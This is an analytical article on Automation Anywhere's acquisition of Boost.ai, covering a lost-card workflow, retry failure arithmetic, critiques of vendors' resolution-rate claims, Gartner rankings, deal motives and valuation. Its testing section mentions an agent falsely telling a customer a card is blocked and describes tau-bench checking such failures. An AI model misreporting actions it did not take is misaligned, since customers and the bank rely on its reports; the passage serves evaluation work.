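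The simplest design would use one of Boost.ai's Action Hooks. When a customer reported a lost card, the hook would call the platform, and Mozart would start the bank's lost-card process. A bank that owned both products could probably have built this before the sale. The technical value of the deal therefore depends on whether the companies build something better, such as prebuilt connections that banks don't have to develop themselves.

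Besides starting the process, the connection has to return the result of each step to Boost.ai's agent before the agent can tell the customer that his card is blocked. If the result takes too long, the agent has to say so rather than guess.

The companies will also have to decide which product's orchestrator is in charge, because both have one. Boost.ai's selects the agent that handles the conversation, and Mozart assigns each step of the work. These roles overlap when something fails. If Boost.ai's software gets no reply and resends a request that Mozart is already retrying, the bank may carry it out twice.

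### The lost card, step by step

In Automation Anywhere's own example, a customer reports a lost card and Boost.ai answers. The platform then uses the core banking system and the CRM to block the card and order another, texts the customer a reference and writes the audit trail, according to Dina. The table adds an identity check at the start. Its systems, permissions and responses to failure illustrate how a careful bank might fill in details the example leaves out.

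| Step | System | Permission needed | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Electronic ID or one-time code service | Confirm who the customer is | Let him try again, then pass him to an employee |
| Block the card | Core banking system | Block this customer's cards, but not unblock them | Retry at once, then alert staff on duty |
| Order a new card | Core banking system and card maker | Order one replacement to the address on record | Keep the old card blocked and look for an existing order before retrying |
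| Update the CRM | CRM | Add a note to this customer's record | Retry later, without holding up the card |
| Text a reference | Text-message service | Send an approved text to the number on record | Retry, and show the reference in the chat |
| Write the audit trail | Protected log | Add entries, but not change or delete them | Store entries elsewhere until the log works again |

The companies haven't said which product would check identity. Boost.ai would be a natural choice because it already offers connections to authentication services. In Norway, a bank could use BankID, an electronic ID. BankID's *Safe Conversation* lets callers to customer service confirm their identity through an app notification. Google Cloud's template instead sends a code to the registered phone number.

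Both methods fail if the phone was lost or stolen with the card. A bank may therefore accept weaker proof for blocking a card than for ordering one. Wrongly blocking a card inconveniences its owner, but the owner may lose money if a thief orders a new card to his own address.

The agent also has to block the right card. In Google Cloud's example, the customer has four cards, and the agent asks for the last four digits and repeats them before continuing. Boost.ai's agent would need to do the same, because blocking the wrong card would leave the lost one active.

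The audit trail comes last in the company's example, but the platform should record each step as it happens. Otherwise, a job that failed halfway would leave no record of the steps it had completed. The conversation and the actions also need a shared reference number, or a bank investigating a complaint would have to match Boost.ai's transcript to Automation Anywhere's log by hand.

#### A blocked card and no replacement

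If the block succeeds but the card maker's system is down when the platform tries to order the replacement, the card should stay blocked, because somebody on the bus may have picked it up. Many computer systems normally undo the completed steps when a job fails halfway, which in this case would reopen the card.

The platform should instead record that the old card is blocked and the replacement still has to be ordered. It can retry the order every few minutes and, if that keeps failing for perhaps an hour, give the case to an employee. Meanwhile, the customer should receive a text saying that the bank has blocked his card but hasn't yet ordered a new one. If the bank used a single text for the whole procedure, such as "Your card is blocked and a new one is on its way", he would wait for a card that nobody had ordered.

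The customer may also contact the bank again before the employee gets to his case. Google Cloud's template allows for this in one of its sample conversations, where the agent finds that the card is already permanently locked, skips that step and offers to order the replacement. Boost.ai's agent could do the same only if it could look up the state of the earlier job.

#### A retry that orders two cards

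A more awkward failure happens when a step succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. For example, the platform asks the core banking system for a new card. The system creates the order, but the connection drops before it can reply. After thirty seconds, the platform treats the request as failed and sends it again. The system creates a second order, and the customer receives two cards. At some banks, issuing the second card may cancel the first.

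Retrying the block is harmless, because blocking a blocked card changes nothing. Repeating an order creates another order, so the platform needs a way to recognise a repeat. The usual solution is to attach a unique number to the request and send the same number with every retry. If the banking system has already handled a request with that number, it returns the original result instead of creating another order.

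Old systems may not support such numbers, and a screen bot can enter one only if the screen has a reference field. In those cases, the platform can check for an existing order before it retries. In Google Cloud's template, the bank's system reports whether it has reissued the card and whether the new one is in the post. This check works only if new orders appear promptly. If the old system processes orders once a night, the platform will find nothing at 22:14:35 and order the second card anyway. With such a system, it is better for the platform to wait or ask an employee when a result is uncertain.

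### Why small error rates add up

Jobs with many steps can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the six steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all six succeed is about 89% (0.98⁶). At 95% per step, it is about 74%.

Retries improve these figures a lot, but the size of the improvement depends on why the steps fail. The table compares no retry with two kinds of single retry. In the first, the retry is as likely to work as the original attempt, which might be the case after a dropped connection. In the second, the retry fixes only half of the failures because the rest have a lasting cause, such as an invalid address.

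| Success rate of each step | All six succeed, no retry | Retry as likely to work as the first attempt | Retry fixes half of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 89% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% | 98.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 53% | 94% | 74% |

The bottom row shows why a bank would script the lost-card procedure. Joshi and Burgelman give 90% as the accuracy of PRE's predictions. If an agent chose each of the six steps itself with that accuracy, it would get the whole sequence right only about half the time. Retrying wouldn't help much, because an agent that misunderstood the situation once may well misunderstand it again.

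Real steps don't fail independently. When the core banking system is down, the bank can neither block the card nor order a new one. If failures tend to coincide, more jobs succeed than you would get by multiplying the steps' success rates. If all six steps always failed together, and each succeeded 98% of the time, 98% of jobs would succeed. But the failures would then come in batches, and hundreds of customers might need an employee in the same hour.

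Some of the six steps also matter more than others. Failing to block a card can lose the customer or the bank money, whereas a missing CRM note is a nuisance. So a bank should look at the success rate for blocking cards separately from the rate for the whole job.

Checks let the platform respond to failures, though they don't prevent them as retries can. After the platform orders the block, it can read the card's status from the core banking system to confirm that the card is blocked. If each step succeeded 98% of the time and nothing was retried, about 1,140 of 10,000 lost-card jobs would have a fault somewhere. If the checks caught nine in ten of those faulty jobs, about 110 customers would still wrongly believe that the bank had settled everything.

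Fixed limits on actions also help. The consulting firm BCG argues that they can stop an agent from starting an action it isn't allowed to take, but don't eliminate failures caused by wrong data, faulty code or a weak policy. For example, a rule that new cards can be sent only to the address on record won't stop a card from going to the wrong place if that address is wrong.

Human approval can catch some of these errors, but it does little for the job as a whole if it covers only one step. Suppose an employee's approval raises the success rate of ordering the card from 95% to 99.5%, while the other five steps stay at 95%. The chance that all six succeed rises only from 74% to 77%. Approving every step would help more, but the bank would then have automated little of the job.

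People also pay less attention when the software is usually right. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this "automation complacency". An employee who has approved 300 correct orders in a row may not look closely at the next one. A bank could reduce this problem by letting the software block cards and order most replacements without approval, and having employees review only the risky orders, such as a new card for a customer whose address changed last week.

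## How good is the evidence for the companies' claims?

Almost all the published results come from Boost.ai, Automation Anywhere or their customers. The most prominent is Boost.ai's average resolution rate of over 90%, which probably doesn't mean that nine in ten customers get their problem solved. Two of its best-known customers, the Norwegian bank DNB and a credit union in Michigan, report that their AI agents complete between half and three quarters of chats without an employee. That is still a good result, but a bank that planned its staffing around the 90% figure would have too few employees.

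### What counts as a resolved request

A resolution rate is the share of conversations that a company counts as resolved. Companies differ in what they count as resolved and which conversations they include in the calculation.

The strictest approach is to ask the customer. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from the customer-service software maker Intercom, calls a resolution "hard" if the customer confirms that the answer solved the problem and "soft" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves may have got an answer, or may have lost patience and phoned instead. One Microsoft product also counts silence as resolution if the session times out after the agent has reached its closing step. Google Cloud is more careful, and its *Virtual agent chat dashboard* lists customers who leave partway through as a separate category.

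Other companies count every conversation that doesn't reach an employee. Zendesk, another maker of customer-service software, calls this the deflection rate and includes conversations that end with the agent failing to understand. An agent that understood no messages and couldn't transfer customers to an employee would have a deflection rate of 100%.

Zendesk also offers stricter measures. One requires that the agent recognised what the customer wanted and understood the last message, and that nobody tried to bring in an employee. Another also uses an LLM to judge from the conversation whether the customer got what they asked for.

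An LLM can check far more conversations than staff could, but a wrong answer often looks fine in a transcript. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* also points out that most suppliers use their own AI to grade their own work, sometimes when their pay depends on the grade. Fin has a stake in this argument because it sells customer-service agents and its own scoring method, but suppliers that grade themselves do have a conflict of interest.

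The table below applies eight ways of counting to the same 1,000 conversations, which are invented:

- 300 customers get help and confirm it.
- 250 get help and leave without a word.
- 150 leave with an answer that doesn't help, though only 20 of them click "no" when the agent asks.
- 50 leave after the agent fails to understand them.
- 250 go to an employee, 200 of them because the bank reserves the subject for staff.

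The conversations contain 4,000 customer messages, of which the agent fails to recognise 200.

| What the company counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who confirm that they got help | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Customers who really got help | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Conversations that pass an AI check, which misses 90 unhelpful answers | 640 of 1,000 | 64% |
| Conversations that end with an understood message and no employee | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
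| Conversations that end without an employee | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| The same, leaving out subjects that the bank reserves for staff | 750 of 800 | 94% |
| Positive ratings, out of all ratings | 300 of 320 | 94% |
| Messages that the agent recognises | 3,800 of 4,000 | 95% |

The agent helped 55% of the customers, but its supplier could advertise anything from 30% to 95% without making up a number. Real products use some of the methods that produce higher figures. HCLSoftware's *Quick Statistics*, for example, divides positive ratings by all ratings, which leaves out everyone who gave no rating.

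The rate also depends on how long the company waits to see whether customers come back. Many contact centres count a problem as resolved if the customer doesn't contact them again within 30 days, whereas Zendesk waits three days, according to *Gartner Magic Quadrant for Conversational AI Platforms 2026* (Mitchell, 2026). Suppose 80 of the 750 customers who never reached an employee contact the bank again within three days, and another 60 do so by day 30. The rate is then 67% with a three-day wait and 61% with a 30-day wait.

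Even after a long wait, a company can miss customers who return through another channel. In the Intercom forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), one user points out that Intercom withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer emails or calls three days later. This could be a big omission for a bank, because customers worried about money often phone.

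### Which method Boost.ai probably uses

Boost.ai advertises its 90% average alongside totals of more than 200 large customers and 228 million conversations, but gives no formula for it. Boost.ai's *How do you measure success when it comes to Conversational AI?* (2023) advised each customer to decide for itself what success looks like. That is sensible for a bank with its own goals, but if Boost.ai's customers followed the advice, an average of their resolution rates would mix several of the methods in the table. The average also depends on whether a small credit union counts as much as DNB.

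In *Conversational AI powered Virtual Agents (intelligent chatbots), Voice and IVR*, an older entry in the UK government catalogue, Boost.ai credited its intent-sorting software for resolution rates above 90%, so the company may have been counting messages that the software recognised. Calabrio, which makes contact-centre software, distinguishes the share of messages understood from the share of conversations that never reach staff in its *Bot Analytics glossary*.

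Boost.ai has since come to rely more on LLMs, yet it still advertises "over 90%". We would expect this if the measure was already close to its ceiling, but it is only weak evidence of that, because "over 90%" could also describe an improvement from 91% to 99%.

### MSU Federal Credit Union

One customer's results make the message-counting explanation more likely. Boost.ai's customer story, *Meet ‘Fran,’ the MSUFCU AI agent handling over 20,000 requests per month*, reports a 98% resolution rate for Fran, the agent used by MSU Federal Credit Union in Michigan. But in the same story, Ashleigh Ashbrook, the credit union's vice president for digital service, says that 75% of member conversations end with Fran.

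Ashbrook says that 75% of conversations ended without an employee, so Boost.ai's 98% must measure something else. Most likely, it is the share of messages that Fran recognises, or it leaves out conversations that Fran passes to staff. Boost.ai doesn't say who calculated the 98% or how.

The volume is uncertain as well. Boost.ai writes in its headline that Fran handles more than 20,000 "requests" a month, but in the text below that she receives more than 20,000 "messages". At four messages per conversation, 20,000 messages would be about 5,000 conversations. But another Boost.ai page, *Conversational AI for credit unions*, lists 45,000 conversations a month for the same credit union. Every conversation with a member contains at least one message, so the two figures must come from different periods or different methods. Fran also opens automatically on some web pages, and Boost.ai may have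 counted those appearances as conversations.

Ashbrook says Fran did the work of about 55 full-time employees in a year. If those employees split 20,000 messages a month equally, each would handle about 360, or 17 per working day, which is a very light load. *Conversational AI for credit unions* pairs 45,000 conversations a month with 60 employees, or about 36 per working day each, which is believable. The number of employees saved was therefore probably calculated from the larger volume.

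Still, the credit union has put a lot of work into Fran, and this seems to have improved it. The resolution rate was 81.1% when Fran relaunched in September 2021, and the credit union's trainers raised it to 98% over the following months. They also expanded Fran's list of intents from about 650 at the end of 2022 to about 4,000 in early 2025. Boost.ai last updated the story in June 2025, when the credit union was still planning to trial an LLM, so the results mostly concern the older, intent-based software.

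In *MSU Federal Credit Union Automates 75% of Chats*, a second supplier, the contact-centre software company Five9, credits its own AI agents with automating 75% of the credit union's chats. The credit union may well run Fran inside Five9's system, in which case both suppliers are advertising the same 75%.

### DNB

Customers of DNB, Norway's largest bank, have about 2.5 million conversations a year with its Boost.ai agent, Aino, by Boost.ai's count. In *How DNB automated 20% of all customer service traffic*, the bank reports that Aino automates 50–60% of incoming chats and about 22% of customer service across all channels. The bank measured both shares itself. The second is more useful than a resolution rate because it includes customers who phone or email.

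The story also gives figures for 2021, when Aino automated 55% of chats and 20% of all customer service. If all that automation happened in chat, chat made up about 36% of the bank's customer service (20 ÷ 55), and automating every chat would still have left almost two thirds of the work. A bank whose customers mostly phone should expect a chat agent to automate a smaller share of its customer service than DNB's did.

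DNB's approach also raises Aino's share of chats. Since October 2018, the bank has sent everyone who seeks help through its website to Aino before an employee. This saves staff from answering simple questions, but some customers probably give up before they reach a person, and DNB doesn't explain how it counts them. Customer satisfaction with Aino reached a record 68% in the third quarter of 2020. If that figure is the share of raters who were satisfied, as is usual, about a third weren't.

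Boost.ai updated the page in March 2026, but the results on it that have dates are from 2020 and 2021. They are evidence that a large bank has relied on the software for years, though they don't show how well the current version works.

A benchmark from Comm100, a supplier of chat software, suggests that DNB's result is good but not extraordinary. Comm100's *What Percentage of Chats Can AI Chatbots Resolve?* finds that AI closes 44.8% of chats across industries without an employee. The comparison is rough, because Comm100's customers may receive easier or harder questions than DNB does. Still, it makes the 90% figure seem even less likely to be a share of whole conversations.

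DNB also has an agent, Juno, that helps its staff look up the bank's procedures. *How DNB transformed customer service operations and enhanced human agent efficiency* reports that Juno answered more than two million questions in 2022. Juno has "consistently high accuracy rates of 80%", according to the older DNB story. That rate is tolerable for staff because an experienced employee can often spot a wrong answer and look further, which a customer usually can't do.

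### Automation Anywhere's results

Automation Anywhere's evidence comes mainly from technical support and IT help desks. Employees who contact an IT help desk have usually signed in already, and many of their requests are routine, such as a new password. Bank customers have to prove who they are first, and a mistake can cost them money.

In October 2025, Automation Anywhere (2025) announced "83% Faster Resolution Times" in its own customer support. The company explains further down in the release that this figure applies only to the 32% of technical cases that its agents resolved without staff.

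The comparison may also be unfair to the staff. Suppose employees used to close easy cases in 2 hours and hard ones in 12. The company then gives the easy cases to AI agents, which also close them in 2 hours. The employees have only hard cases left, so the agents are 83% faster than the employees, although no customer gets help sooner. The agents probably did speed up some cases, since they can start work at once and at night. But to measure this, the company would have to compare similar cases, and it doesn't say it did.

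The release includes other signs of improvement, such as a 12% rise in the company's Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend it. The company also reworked its customer portal, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the AI agents.

In May 2026, Automation Anywhere announced that its Autonomous Service Desk had fulfilled more than one billion IT service requests, according to TechIntelPro's *Automation Anywhere Surpasses 1 Billion AI Service Requests* (2026). The product probably comes largely from Aisera, which Automation Anywhere had bought six months earlier for its IT agents. If so, most of the billion requests must date from before the purchase. The total shows that the software has been used heavily, but not how many requests it handled well.

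The company also says its agents resolve more than 80% of employees' requests on average. That figure comes from an analysis of "millions" of requests, which may be less than 1% of the billion. TechIntelPro doesn't report how the company chose those requests or what it counted as resolved.

The named example is BDO Canada, an accounting and consulting firm, with an "auto-resolution" rate of 84%, a 72% improvement in productivity and projected savings of $1.9 million. Marco De Lisi, a senior IT manager at BDO, says the firm is "very pleased with the rollout", which is better evidence than a figure not tied to a named customer. But the announcement doesn't give the number of requests, the period measured or the results before the rollout. If BDO's staff mostly ask for passwords and software access, 84% may be an ordinary result.

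Automation Anywhere's total of half a billion agent and automation executions a year is also less impressive than it sounds. It averages about 125,000 a year for each of the company's roughly 4,000 customers, or about 340 a day, which one busy bot could handle. Customers evidently use the platform for real work, but the total doesn't show how many executions succeeded.

### The Gartner ranking

Gartner named Boost.ai a Leader in only one of the four most recent editions of its ranking of conversational AI platforms, and Boost.ai is not a Leader now. Dina wrongly reports that Gartner has named it a leader four years in a row.

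The ranking, called the Magic Quadrant, rates suppliers on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Leaders do well on both, while Challengers have a dependable product but do less to shape the market. *Gartner Magic Quadrant for Conversational AI Platforms 2025* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Boost.ai moved up from Challenger to Leader in August 2025. *Gartner Magic Quadrant for Conversational AI Platforms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reports that it dropped back to Challenger in July 2026. The 2025 ranking was the first in more than two years, so Gartner can't have ranked Boost.ai in four consecutive years, as a Leader or otherwise.

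Somebody seems to have turned four appearances in Gartner's ranking into four years as a Leader, either in the announcement of the sale or in Dina's article. The mistake probably began with the word "recognized". In *boost.ai named a Leader in the 2025 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, the company said that Gartner had recognised it "for the third consecutive year", a count that includes a place in any of the ranking's four groups. By that count, 2026 was the fourth year. Boost.ai itself advertises the Challenger placing.

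According to Fisher, Gartner had three concerns about Boost.ai in 2026: its customer base grew only modestly in 2025, its latest funding round was smaller than those of comparable companies, and it spent relatively little on fundamental research. Gartner still placed Boost.ai's professional services and installation speed among the best in the group. None of the concerns is about wrong answers or failed requests, so they matter more to a bank that wants to use the software for ten years than to one that wants to know how well it works today.

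The purchase could help Boost.ai with money and research, but Gartner may not agree. Gartner moved Cognigy from Leader to Visionary after NiCE bought the company, and warned that a takeover can change a supplier's product plans and reduce its research.

In *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Conversational AI Platforms*, Boost.ai attributed its placing to its "deliberate focus" on regulated industries and called itself "a Challenger for being too good at the hard stuff". This doesn't answer Gartner's concerns. Fisher lists Boost.ai's appeal to regulated industries among the company's strengths, so that focus is unlikely to have kept it from a higher placing.

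The downgrade is also limited evidence. Gartner describes its reports as opinions, not statements of fact. The 2026 edition evaluates 14 suppliers in a market of more than 650, and Mitchell is surprised that it leaves out Sierra and Decagon, two highly valued makers of customer-service agents. Some people in the industry also objected to the results. Richard Brown, managing director of the software company converse360, wrote that the ranking "makes no sense to me", according to Fisher.

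Gartner has placed Automation Anywhere among the Leaders in RPA for eight consecutive years, according to Automation Anywhere's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for RPA*. This supports the company's reputation for bots, but RPA is a different market from conversational AI, so the ranking doesn't support Boost.ai's reputation there.

### Testing whether the agent did the job

The main test of the combined product is whether the bank's records are correct after the conversation. An agent might tell a customer that it has blocked his card when it hasn't, and he would leave satisfied.

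In 2024, Sierra released tau-bench, a test for this kind of failure. An AI model plays a customer of an invented shop or airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for changing the company's database. After the conversation, the test compares the database with what it would contain if the agent had acted correctly. The agent fails if, for example, it gives an insistent customer a refund that the policy forbids. CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce published in 2025, sets tasks in a mock CRM and also checks whether agents refuse to reveal confidential information.

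Tau-bench repeats each task to see whether the agent is reliable. Its measure, written pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, its score for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has an ordinary success rate of 75%. Its score for four attempts is C(6, 4) ÷ C(8, 4), which is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%.

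Repeating each task can reveal differences between agents with the same average success rate. For example, two agents might each succeed 90% of the time. If the first always fails the same tenth of the tasks, perhaps those that involve joint accounts, it still completes 90% of the tasks in all eight of eight attempts. If the second fails at random, that share falls to about 43% (0.9⁸). The first agent is much easier for a bank to use because staff can take over joint accounts, whereas nobody knows in advance which customers will have a problem with the second.

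Developers mostly use these tests to compare AI models. Boost.ai adds routing and guardrails to a model, and Automation Anywhere adds fixed steps. These additions could make the finished product much more reliable than the model alone, or introduce new faults, so a model's score is a poor substitute for a test of the product.

Dina's account of the sale includes no results from the two companies' products working together. The closest real examples come from Boost.ai's existing customers. Fran can lock and unlock credit cards, and can move money between accounts for members who have proved their identity, so Boost.ai's software already does part of the lost-card job without Automation Anywhere. DNB has connected Juno to its RPA systems, which is close to the combination Automation Anywhere now proposes, but Juno serves employees rather than customers.

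Neither customer story gives a success rate for these actions. Fran's 98% and 75% figures cover everything Fran handles, including simple questions about the credit union's services, so they don't show how often Fran locks a card when a member asks.

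## Why did the two sides make the deal?

The deal probably had two main reasons, though both are partly inference. Nordic Capital had held its stake in Boost.ai for more than five years by the time of the sale, and private equity firms often sell after about that long. Automation Anywhere wants to charge for finished work instead of licences, which is easier for a supplier that also controls the conversation where the work begins.

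### How Boost.ai grew

Boost.ai's three founders started out in Stavanger in 2016 and built the product with real data from SR-Bank, a Norwegian regional bank, according to Patria Private Equity Trust, which invested in Boost.ai alongside Nordic Capital. The data helped a lot because a new company has no customer messages of its own to train a classifier on. In December 2017, the bank's investment arm, Finstart Nordic, invested 8.3 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), or about $1 million, according to Nordic 9's *Boost AI secured NOK 8.3M in funding from SR-Bank* (2017).

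Boost.ai was the first investment by Evolution, Nordic Capital's fund for mid-sized companies. According to Patria, Nordic Capital was attracted to Boost.ai because few companies used conversational AI yet and because it thought it could make Boost.ai's management and sales more professional. Lars Selsås was chief executive when the fund invested. Jerry Haywood replaced him in 2022, and Selsås stayed on the board.

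*BOOST AI AS*, a profile of the Norwegian company at the centre of the business, has the most detailed accounts. Amounts in the table are in millions of kroner.

| Year | Revenue | Loss after tax | New capital from shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 101 | 20 | Not known |
| 2022 | 128 | 23 | 60 |
| 2023 | 158 | 35 | 60 |
| 2024 | Not known | About 54 | 77 |

The 2024 loss is an estimate based on the fall in the company's retained earnings. The profile lists zero revenue for that year, which must mean the data is missing.

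Shareholders therefore added about NOK 197 million (roughly €18 million) in three years, well above the company's losses of about NOK 112 million over the same period. The company probably recorded some of its development spending as an asset instead of a cost, which makes the reported loss smaller than the cash it used.

Boost.ai's total revenue was €25 million in 2025, according to Nordic Capital's page on its investment. An earlier version of the page gave €15 million for 2023. Revenue therefore grew by about 29% a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly faster than the Norwegian company's growth of 27% in 2022 and 23% in 2023.

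Headcount rose only from 135 to 140 over those two years, so revenue per employee went from about €111,000 to €179,000. This should have helped Boost.ai reduce its losses, though higher spending on LLMs may have offset some of the gain. The 2025 result would show whether losses fell, but the published accounts stop at 2024.

### How many customers does it have?

Nordic Capital's *Spotlight on AI* (January 2024) reported that more than 500 organisations used Boost.ai. The company now advertises more than 200 large customers. It is unlikely to have lost 300 customers while its revenue grew by two thirds, so the two figures probably measure different things.

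The lower figure leaves out small customers. The higher one may also count several organisations under one contract, such as a group of savings banks that share an agent, which would make it closer to a count of installations than of paying customers. The 2025 revenue works out to €125,000 per customer with 200 customers and €50,000 with 500. Both are believable averages for this kind of software, so revenue doesn't show which customer count is right.

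The conversation totals are harder to reconcile. Boost.ai had automated more than 60 million interactions from 2016 to January 2024, according to Nordic Capital, and it now advertises 228 million conversations. If both figures measure the same thing, its software has since handled about 60 million conversations a year, roughly as many each year as in that whole earlier period. Growth in phone calls and in large customers could explain part of the increase, but more likely the earlier figure left out conversations that went to an employee.

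By January 2024, Boost.ai's customers included nine of the top ten banks in Norway, four of the top five Nordic insurers and two of the top four Nordic telecoms companies.

### Why the owners might have sold

A private equity fund collects money from investors such as pension funds, buys companies and has to return the money with a profit. Most funds last about ten years and keep each company for perhaps three to seven. Boost.ai was Evolution's first investment, so the fund's investors probably expected it to be among the first sold.

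Waiting also lowers the yearly return unless the company keeps gaining value. A fund that doubles its money in five years earns about 15% a year, compared with about 9% if doubling takes eight years.

The fund's age would be enough to explain the sale, but Boost.ai's owners had other possible reasons.

One reason for the deal was the cost of competing. Dina reports that Boost.ai's rival Sierra is raising $1.75 billion. That is about sixty times Boost.ai's revenue in 2025. Nordic Capital could have kept adding a few million euros a year, but this wouldn't have paid for research or a sales force on Sierra's scale. Boost.ai's fall from the Leaders in Gartner's ranking in July 2026 probably added to the pressure to sell, if the two sides were still negotiating then.

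Growth in Norway was also getting harder for Boost.ai. It already served nine of the country's top ten banks, so it had to sell them more or find customers abroad. It expanded into the UK, the rest of Europe and the US, where it was less well known and probably spent more to win each customer.

Boost.ai's owners may have sold partly because LLMs had weakened its technical advantage. In the January 2024 interview, Boost.ai's leaders said that a typical bank used 1,200 to 1,300 intents and a public body about 6,000, whereas most rival products could handle only 300 to 400. Handling more intents was an advantage while staff had to prepare each one, but LLMs can now route messages without prepared intents, so a rival no longer needs years of work to cover as many subjects. The owners may have concluded that Boost.ai's customers and its experience with regulated businesses would hold their value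 better than its classifier.

The founders had money at stake too. *BOOST AI AS* lists indirect holdings of about 14% for Lars Selsås, 4% for Iversen and 3% for Hadle Selsås. A sale let them exchange shares that were hard to sell for cash or for shares in a much larger company.

### What the price might have been

A common way to estimate an undisclosed price is to take the ratio of price to yearly revenue in similar deals and multiply it by the acquired company's revenue. For Boost.ai, this produces a range too wide to be useful.

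The best-documented similar deal is ServiceNow's purchase of Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for employees. *ServiceNow buys AI agent company Moveworks for $2.85 billion* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Moveworks had passed $100 million in annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by September 2024. The price was therefore at most 28.5 times the run rate. ServiceNow's reasoning was close to Automation Anywhere's. Gina Mastantuono, ServiceNow's finance chief, told Fortune that its agents mostly automated back-end tasks, while Moveworks had built an "elegant front-end".

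At the low end, the median price for Nordic software companies was 4.4 times sales in the year to March 2023, according to Deloitte's *M&A sector report Nordic software and IT services Q1 2023* (2023). Automation Anywhere itself was between the low and high ends in 2022, at 10.7 times recurring revenue, based on Sacra's estimates of its value and recurring revenue.

The last column of the table assumes that Boost.ai's revenue grew by another 29% in 2026, to about €32 million.

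| Basis for the ratio | Ratio | Price on 2025 revenue | Price on assumed 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic software deals, 2022–23 | 4.4 | €110 million | €140 million |
| Automation Anywhere, 2022 | 10.7 | €270 million | €340 million |
| Moveworks, 2025 | 28.5 | €710 million | €910 million |

The highest price is about eight times the lowest, and each ratio has a weakness. Deloitte's median is more than three years old and covers all kinds of software companies, including slow-growing ones. Sacra's figures are estimates for a much larger company. The Moveworks ratio is probably too high, because the company's revenue must have grown between September 2024 and the sale in March 2025. If its run rate had reached $130 million by then, the ratio would be about 22, and applying that to Boost.ai's 2025 revenue would give a price of €550 million instead of €710 million.

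Other recent deals don't narrow the range. In 2025, NiCE agreed to buy Cognigy for about $955 million, and Workday agreed to buy Sana, a Swedish AI company, for about $1.1 billion. HCLSoftware is paying €9 million for the RPA company Robotiq.ai, according to The Recursive's *Croatian RPA Platform Robotiq.ai To Be Acquired By Indian HCLSoftware* (2026). Adding these deals to the table would require reliable revenue figures from about the time of each sale to calculate their price-to-revenue ratios.

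The price seems more likely to have been in the lower half of the range, because Boost.ai was still losing money in 2024 and its 2025 revenue was little more than a quarter of what Moveworks had when ServiceNow bought it. But a second bidder could have raised the price a lot, or a need to sell quickly could have lowered it.

### Automation Anywhere's move from bots to agents

Automation Anywhere has expanded into new parts of the automation business through acquisitions for several years. In December 2021 it agreed to buy FortressIQ, a San Francisco company that makes process discovery and mining software, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised on the deal. This software analyzes how employees work and identifies tasks worth automating. An insurer might learn, for example, that its staff copy the same address between three programs 400 times a day. FortressIQ helped Automation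 Anywhere find more tasks for its bots, and later acquisitions gave people new ways to request tasks.

AI then became a larger part of what the company sold. In June 2024, Automation Anywhere reported that "AI-powered automation customers" accounted for more than 65% of its bookings from new contracts and additions to existing ones. That figure may include ordinary bots bought by customers who also used some AI, so AI's own share was probably lower. By November 2025, the chief executive, Mihir Shukla, was calling the generative AI business "the majority of our bookings".

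He said this when the company bought Aisera for an undisclosed price, according to destinationCRM's *Automation Anywhere Acquires Aisera* (2025). Aisera had started in conversational AI and later moved into agents that carry out tasks. The purchase gave Automation Anywhere more than 100 AI engineers and a conversational product to put in front of its automation platform. Automation Anywhere said at the time the two companies could already deliver "complete automation", from understanding a request to carrying it out.

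The company was therefore in reasonable financial shape to make another acquisition in 2026. In July, Automation Anywhere reported double-digit growth in revenue and recurring revenue for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, along with positive cash flow. It was also profitable on a "non-GAAP" basis, which excludes some costs that standard accounting rules include. Companies often exclude the cost of shares given to staff and the costs of acquisitions.

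These results are hard to judge without amounts, since "double-digit" could mean 10% or 40%. The release is more specific about large customers. The number of companies with more than $1 million in recurring revenue grew by 25% in a year, and the revenue from them grew by 27%, so the average per large customer rose by less than 2%. Most of the increase came from having more customers above $1 million, though those that only just passed it pull the average down.

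### Why buy a second conversational company?

Automation Anywhere had no obvious need for Boost.ai if Aisera had already completed its product line a year earlier. Aisera's agents answer customers as well as employees, so buying Boost.ai was not Automation Anywhere's first move into customer service.

Boost.ai adds experience with phone calls, support for more than 36 languages and a long record with banks and insurers. Voice may be important because Automation Anywhere's announcement of the Aisera deal didn't mention it, although Aisera may well have had some voice software. Languages matter because a bank with customers in Norway, Sweden and Finland needs software that works in all their languages.

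Boost.ai's customers were probably worth more to Automation Anywhere than the software. A bank can take a long time to approve a new supplier, and it usually wants to hear from other banks first. Automation Anywhere already had Aisera's engineers and could have used them to improve its voice and language support, but building a similar list of Nordic banks would have taken much longer.

On a rough calculation, more of the new sales might come from Automation Anywhere's customers than from Boost.ai's. If 5% of Automation Anywhere's roughly 4,000 customers bought Boost.ai's software at €125,000 a year, the average above for large customers, they would add €25 million and double Boost.ai's 2025 revenue. Sacra's estimate of Automation Anywhere's revenue works out at about $160,000 per customer, so if a tenth of Boost.ai's 200 large customers bought the automation platform, they would add only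 about $3 million.

The first calculation may be optimistic, because many of those 4,000 customers use bots for accounting or HR and have no large call centre. Some of the others will already have a chat supplier they like. Still, the calculation shows how a fairly small purchase could pay off even if few Nordic banks bought the automation platform.

It is also possible that Nordic Capital was simply looking for a buyer and Automation Anywhere liked the price. Automation Anywhere could still have had a sensible plan for Boost.ai, even if it hadn't set out to buy the company.

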